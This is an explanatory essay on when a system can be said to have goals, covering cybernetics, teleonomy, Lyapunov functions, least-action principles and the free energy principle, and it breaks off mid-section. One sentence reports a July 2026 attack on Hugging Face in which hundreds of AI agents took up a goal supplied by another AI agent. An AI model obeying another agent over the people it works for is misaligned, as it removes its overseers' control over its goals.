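# What it means for a system to have goals, and how far they can be inferred from its dynamics

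## What is being claimed when a system is said to have a goal?

People often describe how a system changes over time by the end it seems to pursue. They say that a bird flies south to escape the winter, a missile homes in on an aircraft, a company tries to raise its profits, or an AI agent tries to book a flight. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and, more recently, AI researchers have asked when such descriptions are justified, and how much an observer can learn about a system's goal by watching the system or tampering with it.

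Much of the disagreement arises because "it has a goal" can mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

### Three systems and some vocabulary

A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth until friction brings it to rest at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. A hungry rat in an unfamiliar barn noses along the walls, backs out of dead ends and eventually finds the grain.

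The *state* of a system is whatever about it at one moment matters for what happens next: the marble's position and velocity, the room's temperature, or (a much longer list) the rat's location, hunger and memories. The *dynamics* is the rule that says how the state changes over time, with or without noise. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, toward which the dynamics carries the system from many starting points. The bottom of the bowl is one, and so is the narrow band of temperatures around 20°C. The rat has no resting place of this sort, but it does keep coming back to a small range of conditions, warm and fed. (The free energy principle, a theory that came out of neuroscience, takes this kind of persistence as its way into talk of goals.)

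An *objective* is a function that ranks states or whole histories. For the marble, total energy is a better objective than height, because friction always reduces the energy, while the marble gains height on the far side before it settles. For the thermostat, the gap between the room's temperature and 20°C works. An observer can write down an objective whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it.

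Two more terms apply to systems that act on what they observe. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each history of observations; the thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 and off otherwise. A *belief* is a probability distribution over things the system cannot observe directly. Either a system's goal or its beliefs can be at fault without the other. Levine (2026), in the survey *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a drone that has a harmless goal, delivering a pizza, but a map that marks a highway as the address. The pizza ends up in traffic because the drone's belief about the address is wrong.

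### Four claims

With those words in hand, the four claims are these:

- An observer can describe the system's behaviour by an objective, as something the behaviour minimises or maximises.
- The system reaches the same end after a disturbance, such as a push, an obstacle or a different starting point.
- Something inside the system represents the end and guides its action.
- Somebody designed the system for that end, or natural selection shaped it for that end.

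| | An objective describes it | Same end after disturbance | Inner representation of the end | Design or selection for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Yes: its total energy | After a push, yes; past a ridge in the bowl, no | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes: distance from 20°C | After a draught, yes; after a change of wiring, no | Only a dial setting | Yes: an engineer designed it |
| Rat | Probably, but the objective is hard to write down | Yes, often by a new route | Very likely | Yes: natural selection shaped it |

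Most of the interesting problems concern the column on disturbance. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses disturbance as its only criterion, calling a system goal-directed when a large set of starting states ends up in a small set of final ones. A single trip from one address to another therefore doesn't show whether a car steered itself. An observer has to vary the starting point and the traffic before concluding anything.

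By this criterion, even a gas can have a goal. Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper between two chambers who lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. Wherever the molecules start, they finish on the left, so "the gas wants to shrink" is a rather accurate summary of what happens. But if the observer counts the demon as part of the system, many starting states no longer lead to a few final ones, because the demon's memory records where each molecule came from. Whether the system has a goal therefore depends on what the observer includes in it. The same is true of the marble, because the warmth of the bowl retains a trace of where the marble started.

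Samengo accepts the consequence that observers, in a sense, make agents. But the criterion seems too broad, because it counts the marble as an agent just as it does the rat. If there were a ridge across the bowl, the marble would stop behind it, while the rat would go round. Samengo lists getting round obstacles among the typical marks of goal-directed agents, but the formal condition requires only that the entropy of the chosen subsystem falls.

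When an animal goes round an obstacle to get food, its behaviour suggests that something inside it represents the food while the food is out of reach. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already located purpose inside the agent early in the twentieth century. His *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* counts an action as purposeful if it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. Nahas (2025) retells Perry's best example in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of these debates. A person can search for a lost pin in a room that contains no pin. Since there is no pin there to guide the search, the goal must come from something in the searcher. Perry called this a "propensity", but Nahas complains that it was never quite clear what a propensity was.

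### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, the founders of cybernetics (the science of control in animals and machines), proposed classifying a system's behaviour by its inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

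They classify behaviour in steps. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and *passive* if all of that energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal acts back on the system and corrects its course, as in a target-seeking torpedo. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too fast for any signal from the frog to adjust it. Some feedback systems also predict. A cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to.

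The marble fails at the first step because it is passive. The scheme also separates having a goal from having a use. An engineer designs a clock for a purpose, but the clock's movement tends toward no final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, although hitting a target is not part of how it works.

The analogy with machines also led to a hypothesis about the brain. A machine whose feedback is too strong overshoots its target, then overshoots further the other way when it corrects, and so misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths. They therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

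The weak point is the definition of a goal as a final condition. Taylor (1950) criticized it in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, and Nahas reports two of the counterexamples. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, it has reached a final condition that correlates exactly in time with another event, so under this definition it has acquired a purpose by breaking. A roulette wheel, which the 1943 essay had cited as a device built for purposelessness, would also become purposeful if a weight were added to it.

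In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply of the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay. They accepted the result about the roulette wheel and, according to Nahas, revised the scheme to allow passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass and the weighted roulette as instances. But they did not concede that the analysis had to look inside the system. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism is steering.

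It makes very little difference for the man on the road. But the concession about the compass seems to create a problem. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is about as purposeful as a compass needle swinging north, so the energy condition no longer excludes the marble. Nahas also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. On this view, the torpedo's target is the navy's goal, not the torpedo's. An account based only on inputs and outputs cannot make this distinction.

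### Teleonomy and the intentional stance

Biologists had a related problem. They could hardly describe an animal without mentioning what its parts and habits were for, but they did not want to imply that a future event causes a present one. In 1958 the behavioural biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined *teleonomy* to let them describe end-directed systems without that implication. As Nahas reconstructs it, Pittendrigh meant the appearance of design that natural selection leaves behind. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr adopted the word but changed its meaning. For Mayr, a process is teleonomic if it is goal-directed because of the operation of a program, with the genetic program as the main example. On his account, we can say that a wood thrush migrates *in order to* escape the cold because a program governs the migration, and saying only that it migrates "and thereby escapes" leaves out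 why it migrates.

In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the geneticist Francisco Ayala (1970) argued that natural selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures, and that biologists cannot do without teleological explanation. Yet Nahas notes that Ayala used "teleonomic systems" for systems that regulate themselves by negative feedback. The term "teleonomic" was coined to clear up a confusion, but within about a dozen years it had come to cover a history of selection, a program inside the organism, and recovery from disturbance.

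The philosopher Daniel Dennett shifted attention to the observer. To take the *intentional stance* toward a system is to treat it as having beliefs and goals, work out what it would sensibly do given those, and use the answer as a prediction. The attribution earns its place by predicting well. A system that passes is at least an *as-if agent*: its behaviour matches that of a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals, whatever goes on inside. (Later writers have tried to turn the stance into formal tests.)

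Samengo gives a similar reason why people attribute goals at all, which is that it simplifies prediction. Nobody can follow every neuron in a dog's brain, but "the dog wants to bury the bone" is enough to predict most of what matters. But if Maxwell's demon stops working on weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" fails to predict what the gas does on those days, and an observer needs a more complicated model that includes the demon's schedule.

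Levine applies the stance to software. He thinks the old view that only a program's operator has goals is right for calculators and compilers, but less and less useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also points to the July 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal supplied by another AI agent rather than a human. That case makes it hard to trace every machine's goal back to a person who wanted the result.

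### The rewired thermostat

A thought experiment from Levine shows how the four claims differ. The thermostat itself is unchanged, but its output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

Some invented numbers make the effect plain. Let it be 12°C outside, and let the heater, if it ran all the time, hold the room 15 degrees above that. Write $T$ for the room's temperature, $k$ for the rate at which the room leaks heat, and $s$ for the switch, which is 1 when $T$ is below 20 and 0 otherwise. Then

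$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T-12) + 15k\,s.$$

The room's temperature moves toward 27°C when the switch is on and toward 12°C when it is off. It returns to 20°C from either side and hovers there. Suppose an air conditioner of equal strength replaces the heater, so that the $+15$ becomes $-15$. A room at 19°C trips the switch, and the cooling keeps the switch on, so the temperature falls toward −3°C. A room that starts at 25°C also falls toward −3°C, because it cools toward 12°C on its own and trips the switch on the way down.

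After the rewiring, the thermostat's goal depends on what we mean by "goal". An engineer designed it to keep rooms at 20°C, and the dial is still set to 20. But the room no longer returns to 20 after a disturbance, and the objective that fits the room's temperature over time is now something like "as cold as possible". In the terms of Rosenblueth and colleagues, the feedback has changed from negative to positive, so the behaviour is no longer teleological, although nothing in the box has changed. Any purpose identified by the feedback account therefore belonged to the whole loop of box, wires, heater and room.

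We can still say that the thermostat "wants" 20°C if we add that it wrongly "believes" its output warms the room. This predicts the switch's behavior perfectly, but the belief is somewhat hollow because no amount of cold will ever change it. A rat whose usual route to the grain now led away from it would probably try another after a few failures. Levine concludes that the thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed, and that an agent which kept succeeding when they were rewired would need a model of which mechanism does what.

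### From objective to behaviour, and back

An engineer who designs a controller solves the *forward problem* of working out the behaviour from an objective, the dynamics and the agent's beliefs. This can take a lot of computation, but it is well posed except when several actions are equally good. An observer of a finished system faces the *inverse problem* of inferring the objective from the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, one branch of this problem, estimates a reward function (an objective given as a number for each step) from what an agent does.

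Levine notes that when a system's goal and world-model are both unknown, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of the two, so the inverse problem has too many answers. For example, the thermostat turns its output on below 20°C and off otherwise. This is the right policy for an agent that wants the room at 20°C and believes that its output warms the room. It is equally right for an agent that wants the temperature as far from 20°C as possible and believes that its output cools the room and that the room heats up whenever the output is off.

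How bad the problem is depends on what the observer knows. Suppose someone watches the thermostat for one mild week, in which the room stays between 22 and 25°C and the switch never moves. That record fits a dial set to 20, a dial set to 10, or a dead battery. An observer who knows the policy, meaning what the device would do at every temperature, can read off the setting exactly. An experimenter can learn a thermostat's policy in an afternoon by cooling it with ice and warming it with a hairdryer. But a rat's next move may depend on everything that has happened to it, and no experimenter could try more than a small fraction of the possible histories.

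Even the complete policy does not distinguish the thermostat that wants 20°C from the one that wants to get away from it, since both set the switch the same way at every temperature. Rewiring the room would not distinguish them either, because the box responds only to temperature and cannot detect what its output is connected to. An observer who favors the ordinary interpretation is relying on the engineer's intentions or on a preference for simple explanations.

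## When can behaviour be written as minimising something, and is the quantity unique?

The weakest of the four claims about a system's goal is that some objective describes its behaviour. If a system settles down, this claim follows with almost no further assumptions. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that a system with a stable resting state always decreases some function of its state, and there are usually infinitely many such functions.

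### Settling down and going downhill

Let $V(x)$ be the height of a landscape above the state $x$, and write $\dot x$ for the rate at which $x$ changes. The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. A *gradient flow* is a system that always moves the opposite way, at a speed equal to the slope:

$$\dot x = -\nabla V(x).$$

The marble in the bowl is not a gradient flow, because it overshoots the bottom.

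A *Lyapunov function* only has to satisfy a weaker condition, which is that it never increases as the system runs and is lowest where the system settles. *On global Lyapunov functions being Morse* (Jongeneel, 2026) uses a strict version. For a system that obeys $\dot x = f(x)$ and rests at the origin, a function $V$ must be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, it must grow without limit as $x$ moves far from the origin, and $\nabla V\cdot f$ must be negative everywhere except at the origin. Because $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes along the system's path, you can check that $V$ decreases without solving the equations, which is why the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such functions in the 1890s. If you find one, the resting state is *asymptotically stable*, meaning the system stays close to it after a small push and eventually returns.

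The converse theorems run the other way, from stability to the function. Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, credits José Luis Massera with the first one for asymptotic stability. Massera's construction is simple enough to state. Let $\phi(\tau,x)$ be the state that the system reaches at time $\tau$ after starting from $x$, and set

$$V(x)=\int_0^\infty \alpha\big(|\phi(\tau,x)|\big)\,d\tau,$$

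where $\alpha$ is a suitable function of the distance from rest. In words: run the system from $x$, add up how far it is from rest at every moment, and call the total $V(x)$. The total must fall as the system runs, since less and less of the journey remains. For $\dot x=-x$ with $\alpha(s)=s^2$, it comes to $x^2/2$.

Massera constructs $V$ from where the system goes, so this $V$ can hardly explain why the system goes there. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature has a Lyapunov function for the same reason a homing torpedo does. A minimised quantity shows that the system has a stable resting state, which is very weak evidence of purpose.

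Jongeneel cites a result that whenever a single resting state attracts every starting point, some change of coordinates turns the flow into that of $\dot x=-x$. This change is generally not smooth, so it can have creases and distort angles and lengths. But if we ignore that geometry, all such systems with the same number of variables are equivalent.

The theorems apply only to systems that settle. A frictionless pendulum returns to the same state after every full swing, so no function of its state can keep falling as it moves. Kellett notes that a state which is merely stable, meaning that small pushes have only small effects, may have no Lyapunov function unless the function can depend on time. The rat is a little like the pendulum because it eats, gets hungry and eats again, so a quantity that only falls describes its behaviour poorly.

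### One system, many quantities

Take the simplest system in two dimensions:

$$\dot x=-x,\qquad \dot y=-y.$$

From any starting point it heads straight for the origin. Now pick any two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ and let $V=ax^2+by^2$. Along the system's path,

$$\dot V = 2ax\dot x+2by\dot y=-2(ax^2+by^2)=-2V,$$

so $V$ falls whatever $a$ and $b$ are. This is a case of a theorem that Lyapunov himself proved for linear systems $\dot x=Ax$. In Kellett's modern statement, if the origin is asymptotically stable, then for every positive definite matrix $Q$ there is a positive definite $P$ with $A^TP+PA=-Q$, and $x^TPx$ is a Lyapunov function. In our example $P=Q/2$, so tilted functions such as $x^2+xy+y^2$ qualify too.

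If $V$ is supposed to be what the system wants, the choice of $a$ and $b$ matters. With $a=100$ and $b=1$, errors in $x$ are a hundred times as bad as errors in $y$. We could infer from the straight path that $a=b$ if we knew that the system followed the steepest way down, and if we knew how to measure steepness. A system with unequal weights would then correct the more heavily weighted error first, so its path would curve.

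Steepness is height lost per unit of distance, so it depends on what counts as a unit of distance. The rule that assigns a length to each small step is called a *metric*. If a matrix $G$ gives the squared length of a small step $u$ as $u^TGu$, then steepest descent becomes

$$\dot x=-G^{-1}\nabla V(x).$$

Suppose a step $(dx,dy)$ has squared length $2a\,dx^2+2b\,dy^2$. Then for every positive $a$ and $b$, the gradient flow of $ax^2+by^2$ is $\dot x=-2ax/2a=-x$ and $\dot y=-2by/2b=-y$, which is the system we started with. With $a=100$ and $b=1$, an error in $x$ counts a hundred times as much as an equal error in $y$, but the metric also makes it a hundred times as hard to correct, and the two effects cancel. An observer who sees only the path therefore cannot separate the weight on each error from the difficulty of correcting it.

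Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, show that the choice of metric has caused trouble in neuroscience. A 2007 theory proposed that a neuron adjusts two parameters of its response by steepest descent on the mismatch between its output and a target distribution. In 2013 another group kept the same cost but measured distance by the Fisher information metric, a standard way to measure distances between probability distributions, and predicted different dynamics. For a model of synaptic change, the available data fit the ordinary Euclidean metric, but Surace and colleagues doubt that there were enough data to exclude a metric based on metabolic cost. In $n$ dimensions the metric has $n(n+1)/2$ adjustable functions, so the claim that the brain does gradient descent on a given cost predicts rather little about the route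 until someone specifies those functions.

Even knowing the quantity being minimised does not remove the ambiguity. For linear consensus systems, in which each unit moves toward the states of its neighbours, *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) reports that several gradient structures generally fit the same equations.

This freedom is limited only at the resting state. The function $x^4$ is a valid Lyapunov function for $\dot x=-x$, but making the system its gradient flow would require the metric $4x^2$, which is zero at the origin, so every step there would have zero length. Surace and colleagues point out that a suitable metric exists for any smooth Lyapunov function if we leave out the resting state.

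### One quantity, many systems

The ambiguity also runs in the other direction. Add a rotation of speed $w$ to the same system:

$$\dot x=-x+wy,\qquad \dot y=-wx-y.$$

With $w=0$ the system goes straight to the origin. With $w=10$ it spirals in clockwise, turning once every 0.63 units of time and losing about 47% of its distance from the origin on each turn. Yet $x^2+y^2$ falls at exactly the same rate in both cases, because the two terms containing $w$ cancel. (The spiral is not a gradient flow under any smooth metric that covers the origin. Close to its resting state, a gradient flow can only approach along straight directions, each at its own rate.)

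Now let random kicks of equal strength $D$ disturb both axes. The system no longer comes to rest, but the probability of finding it in each place settles to the steady-state density

$$p^*(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi D}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2D}\right).$$

The stationary density $p^*$ does not depend on $w$. The rotation carries probability around circles on which the density is constant, so every patch gains as much probability as it loses. The surprisal, $-\ln p^*$, is therefore $(x^2+y^2)/2D$ plus a constant for every $w$. You could not tell $w=0$ from $w=10$ even with a million snapshots of the system, if they were in no particular order.

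A film would show whether the system rotates, because the rotation reverses direction when the film runs backwards. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* (2022) measures this asymmetry as the relative entropy per unit time between the process and its time-reversal. For our system this is $2w^2$, which is zero only if there is no rotation.

This is an instance of a general decomposition. Write $I=-\ln p^*$ for the surprisal and $\Gamma$ for the matrix that gives the strength of the noise in each direction. If $\Gamma$ is constant and the system is linear, then, in the form that Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, use,

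$$f=-\Gamma\,\nabla I-R\,\nabla I,$$

where $R$ is antisymmetric ($R^T=-R$). The first term descends the surprisal. The second circulates: it changes $I$ at the rate $-\nabla I\cdot R\,\nabla I$, which is zero for any antisymmetric matrix. In the example, $\Gamma$ is $D$ times the identity, and $R$ has $-wD$ in its top right corner and $wD$ in its bottom left.

When the matrices vary from state to state, there is a correction:

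$$f=-(\Gamma+R)\,\nabla I+\nabla\cdot(\Gamma+R),$$

in which component $i$ of the last term is $\sum_j \partial(\Gamma+R)_{ij}/\partial x_j$. The decomposition often goes by the name of Helmholtz, though *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) lists several others, among them the "landscape and flux framework". *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) describes the circulating part as flow on the level sets of the density. This is exactly right when $R$ is constant. When $R$ varies, the correction can carry the system across the level sets, although the density as a whole still stays the same.

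Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, compare the circulation to that in a cup of coffee that somebody keeps stirring after the cream has mixed evenly. The concentrations no longer change, but the liquid keeps going round only because the stirring supplies energy. The free energy principle starts from steady states of this kind, in systems with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues warn that the simple form with constant matrices is an assumption, and that its derivation also requires Gaussian noise without memory.

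The descending part of the motion need not be the goal-seeking part, as the marble shows. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* works out the decomposition for a particle with friction and thermal noise in a potential, which is a fair model of a very small marble. The steady-state density depends only on total energy, and the descending part consists of friction alone. Gravity's pull toward the bottom of the bowl is in the circulating part, because gravity and momentum together only exchange height for speed. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* covers the noise-free version, writing the same kind of system as $\dot x=L\nabla V$ with $V$ the energy. The matrix $L$ is antisymmetric without friction and negative semidefinite with it.

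The noise matters in another way. In the formula for $f$, the matrix $\Gamma$ stands exactly where the inverse metric $G^{-1}$ stood in the gradient flow. So go back to $\dot x=-x$, $\dot y=-y$, and let the kicks have strength $D_x$ along one axis and $D_y$ along the other. The surprisal is now

$$I=\frac{x^2}{2D_x}+\frac{y^2}{2D_y}+\text{constant},$$

which is $ax^2+by^2$ with $a=1/2D_x$ and $b=1/2D_y$. If somebody shakes the system a hundred times harder along $x$, an observer who reads preferences off the surprisal will conclude that it now cares a hundred times less about $x$. Its rule for responding to errors hasn't changed at all. A tightrope walker in a gusty wind strays further from the middle of the rope, but she doesn't want to be in the middle any less.

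### Least time and least action

All of these quantities depend only on the present state. Physics also has principles that rank whole histories, and these have sounded much more like purpose. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light from the assumption that a ray takes the quickest path between two points, which sounds as though light would have to know its destination and compare the routes before setting off. Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed a similar principle of least action for mechanics in the 1740s and thought it was evidence of a wise creator.

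The calculation shows why no foresight is needed. Put a lamp at height $h_1$ above a pond and an eye at depth $h_2$ below the surface, a horizontal distance $d$ away. If the ray enters the water at distance $x$ along the surface, and light travels at speed $v_1$ in air and $v_2$ in water, the journey takes

$$T(x)=\frac{\sqrt{h_1^2+x^2}}{v_1}+\frac{\sqrt{h_2^2+(d-x)^2}}{v_2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

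$$\frac{\sin\theta_1}{v_1}=\frac{\sin\theta_2}{v_2},$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles between the ray and the vertical on the two sides. This is Snell's law, and the eye's position does not appear in it. Light leaves the lamp in every direction, bends at the surface according to the angle and the two speeds, and ends up all over the bottom of the pond. The destination comes in only when we ask about the one ray that reached the eye.

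The same argument works for mechanics. The *action* of a history is $S=\int L(q,\dot q,t)\,dt$, where the *Lagrangian* $L$ is, in simple cases, kinetic energy minus potential energy. The principle requires that small changes to the path between fixed endpoints leave $S$ unchanged to first order. Suppose we alter the path only during a very short interval. Then any change in $S$ comes from that interval, so the condition has to hold there regardless of what happens later. Working this out at every moment gives the Euler–Lagrange equation,

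$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial q},$$

which fixes the acceleration from the position and velocity at the same instant. A path satisfies this local law if and only if it makes the action stationary, so the two formulations describe the same behaviour.

The word "least" is also often wrong. Suppose a round room has a mirrored wall and a radius of 5 metres, with a lamp 3 metres west of the centre and an eye 3 metres east of it. Light can reach the eye by bouncing off the northernmost point of the wall, travelling about 11.7 metres. Every neighbouring point on the wall would give a shorter route, so this path is hard to explain as light trying to arrive early.

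### Equations with no action, and equations with several

Not every equation of motion comes from an action. *The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020) describes the *inverse problem* as deciding whether given equations $\ddot q^i=f^i(q,\dot q,t)$ have the same solutions as the Euler–Lagrange equations of some Lagrangian. *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) says that Hermann von Helmholtz posed the problem in 1887, a year after Sonin had solved it for a single equation, and that Jesse Douglas completed the case of two equations in 1941.

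The test looks for a matrix $M_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial\dot q^i\partial\dot q^j$. Montesinos, Gonzalez and Meza (2026), in *Combining Symmetries and Helmholtz's Conditions to Construct Lagrangians*, state what it must satisfy, with repeated indices summed. $M$ has to be symmetric and invertible, and $\partial M_{ij}/\partial\dot q^k$ must stay the same when $j$ and $k$ change places. Along the motion,

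$$\frac{dM_{ij}}{dt}+\frac12M_{ik}\frac{\partial f^k}{\partial\dot q^j}+\frac12M_{jk}\frac{\partial f^k}{\partial\dot q^i}=0.$$

Finally, $MA$ has to be symmetric, where

$$A=\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\dot q}-2\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}-\frac12\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\dot q}\right)^2.$$

If no $M$ satisfies these *Helmholtz conditions*, there is no Lagrangian.

A small example fails the test:

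$$\ddot x=-\dot y,\qquad \ddot y=-y.$$

Here $y$ is a weight on a spring, and it affects $x$ but $x$ does not affect it. The only nonzero entry of $A$ is $A_{yy}=2$, so $MA$ is symmetric only if $M_{xy}=0$. The equation for $dM_{xy}/dt$ then reduces to $-\tfrac12M_{xx}=0$. The first row of $M$ is therefore zero, so $M$ is not invertible and no Lagrangian exists. The system still moves in an ordinary way, and the absence of an action principle is no more informative about purpose than its presence.

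This verdict changes if we allow two extra variables, $u$ and $v$. If we take $L=u(\ddot x+\dot y)+v(\ddot y+y)$, varying $u$ and $v$ gives back the original equations, so there is an action, but the two new variables correspond to nothing in the system. The verdict can also depend on whether we may multiply the equations by a factor. *The inverse problem of the calculus of variations for discrete systems* (2017) separates Helmholtz's original question, which concerns the equations exactly as written, from the later version that permits multipliers. The equation for a particle slowed by drag, $\ddot x+\lambda\dot x=0$, cannot be derived from an action exactly as written, but it can once we multiply it by $e^{\lambda t}$.

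In fact, it passes more than once. Montesinos and colleagues give two Lagrangians for this particle:

$$L_1=\tfrac12m\dot x^2e^{\lambda t},\qquad L_2=m\left(\dot x\ln|\dot x|-\lambda x\right).$$

The first action integrates kinetic energy with an exponentially growing weight, while the integrand of the second doesn't look like energy. Both give the same equation of motion, but they differ by more than a term that depends only on the endpoints. Physicists usually narrow the choice by requiring a particular symmetry, but here both actions are symmetric under the same stretching of time, and the symmetry gives a different conserved quantity for each.

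### What has to be fixed first

The quantity a system minimises can be unique, but only after the observer has made some choices that observing the system does not settle.

Surace and colleagues show that fixing the metric makes the potential of a gradient flow unique up to an added constant, provided that a potential exists. With ordinary Euclidean distance, for example, the potential for $\dot x=-x$, $\dot y=-y$ must be $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ plus a constant. They suggest getting the metric from biology, perhaps from metabolic cost or from Weber's law, which treats changes of the same relative size as equivalent. Alternatively, one can specify how fast the quantity must fall at each state. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) includes a theorem that this makes the Lyapunov function unique up to a constant, if the system approaches rest exponentially. But specifying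 the rate amounts to specifying the function. In the same example, requiring a rate of $2ax^2+2by^2$ gives the function $ax^2+by^2$, so whoever chooses the rate has already chosen $a$ and $b$.

For surprisal, the observer has to fix the coordinates as well as the noise, because a probability density changes when we relabel the states. Suppose the logarithm of a bacterial colony's size settles into a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The least surprising logarithm is 0, which corresponds to a size of 1, but the density of the size itself peaks at about 0.37. The size the colony "prefers" therefore depends on whether the observer uses size or its logarithm as the coordinate.

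The last choice is the class of functions. Jongeneel gives the example

$$\dot x=-x+xy,\qquad \dot y=-y,$$

which goes to the origin from everywhere but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Starting from $x=1$ and $y=10$, it first carries $x$ up to about 810 before bringing it back, and this overshoot grows exponentially with the starting value of $y$, faster than any polynomial could accommodate. The function $\ln(1+x^2)+y^2$ does the job. An observer who had tried only polynomials would have concluded that the system minimises nothing. If the class is too wide, on the other hand, the search can't fail. Give a score of 0 to whatever the system actually did and 1 to every other history, and any behaviour at all is optimal. (Inferring reward functions runs into the same difficulty, since a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.)

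## How does the free energy principle read goals off persistence?

Surprisal is only one of many quantities that can fall as a system settles. The free energy principle singles it out by adding a boundary. If we can divide the world into a system's inside, its outside and a boundary between them, we can describe the inside as holding beliefs about the outside and acting on those beliefs. Surprisal is higher when the system is in an uncharacteristic state, and we can then describe the system as acting to keep it low.

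The British neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain. According to Millidge and colleagues, the early argument was informal. It held that a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states, so it has to keep its average surprisal low. From 2013, Friston rebuilt the argument on noisy dynamics and Markov blankets, and extended it from brains to anything that lasts. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, say that their theory describes what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories describe what things must do in order to exist.

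Engineers also use the mathematics to build *active inference* agents. They specify the agent's preferences themselves, whereas someone who applies the principle to a bacterium infers its preferences from the states in which it spends its time. Both groups use the terms "free energy", "surprise" and "preferred states", so it is easy to mistake a result about one use for a result about the other.

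### Drawing the boundary

The free energy principle starts with a system that moves according to some rule plus noise, $\dot x=f(x)+\omega$, and has settled into a steady-state density $p^*(x)$. Friston and colleagues think that calling something a thing already assumes such a steady state, because we have to be able to find it in roughly the same range of states later. Millidge and colleagues treat the existence of this density as an axiom. The principle describes how a system with such a density behaves, without proving that any given system has one.

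The next step divides the variables into four groups. *External* states $\eta$ belong to the surroundings and *internal* states $\mu$ to the system's interior. *Sensory* states $s$ and *active* states $a$ lie between them. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* illustrates this with a bacillus, where the membrane represents the sensory states and the actin filaments of the cell's skeleton represent the active ones. The surroundings disturb the membrane, the membrane affects the interior, the interior moves the filaments, and the filaments push on the surroundings, completing the loop.

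The sensory and active states together form the blanket, $b=(s,a)$. They are a Markov blanket if, once we know $b$, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

$$p^*(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p^*(\eta\mid b)\,p^*(\mu\mid b).$$

A clerk in a windowless cellar copies readings from a thermometer, whose probe is outdoors, into a notebook. The notebook is a good guide to the weather. But anyone who already has the thermometer's readings learns nothing more about the weather from the notebook, so the readings are a blanket between the notebook and the weather.

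This condition concerns probabilities, not physical contact. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* gives a three-variable system that meets the condition even though its internal and external variables directly influence each other. Friston and colleagues also state a version for whole histories, in which the internal path is independent of the external path given the blanket's path and the starting point. That version holds whenever neither the internal nor the external variables directly influence the other, and it needs no steady state. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) adopts it, and warns that dynamics with a blanket over paths do not generally produce a steady-state density with a blanket. A claim that a system "has a Markov blanket" may therefore refer to either version, and one does not guarantee the other.

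### From a boundary to beliefs

The blanket separates the inside from the outside, but it also couples them, because both depend on $b$. For each value of $b$ there is an average external state $\boldsymbol\eta(b)$ and an average internal state $\boldsymbol\mu(b)$. The theory needs a *synchronisation map* $\sigma$ that turns the second into the first:

$$\sigma(\boldsymbol\mu(b))=\boldsymbol\eta(b)\quad\text{for every } b.$$

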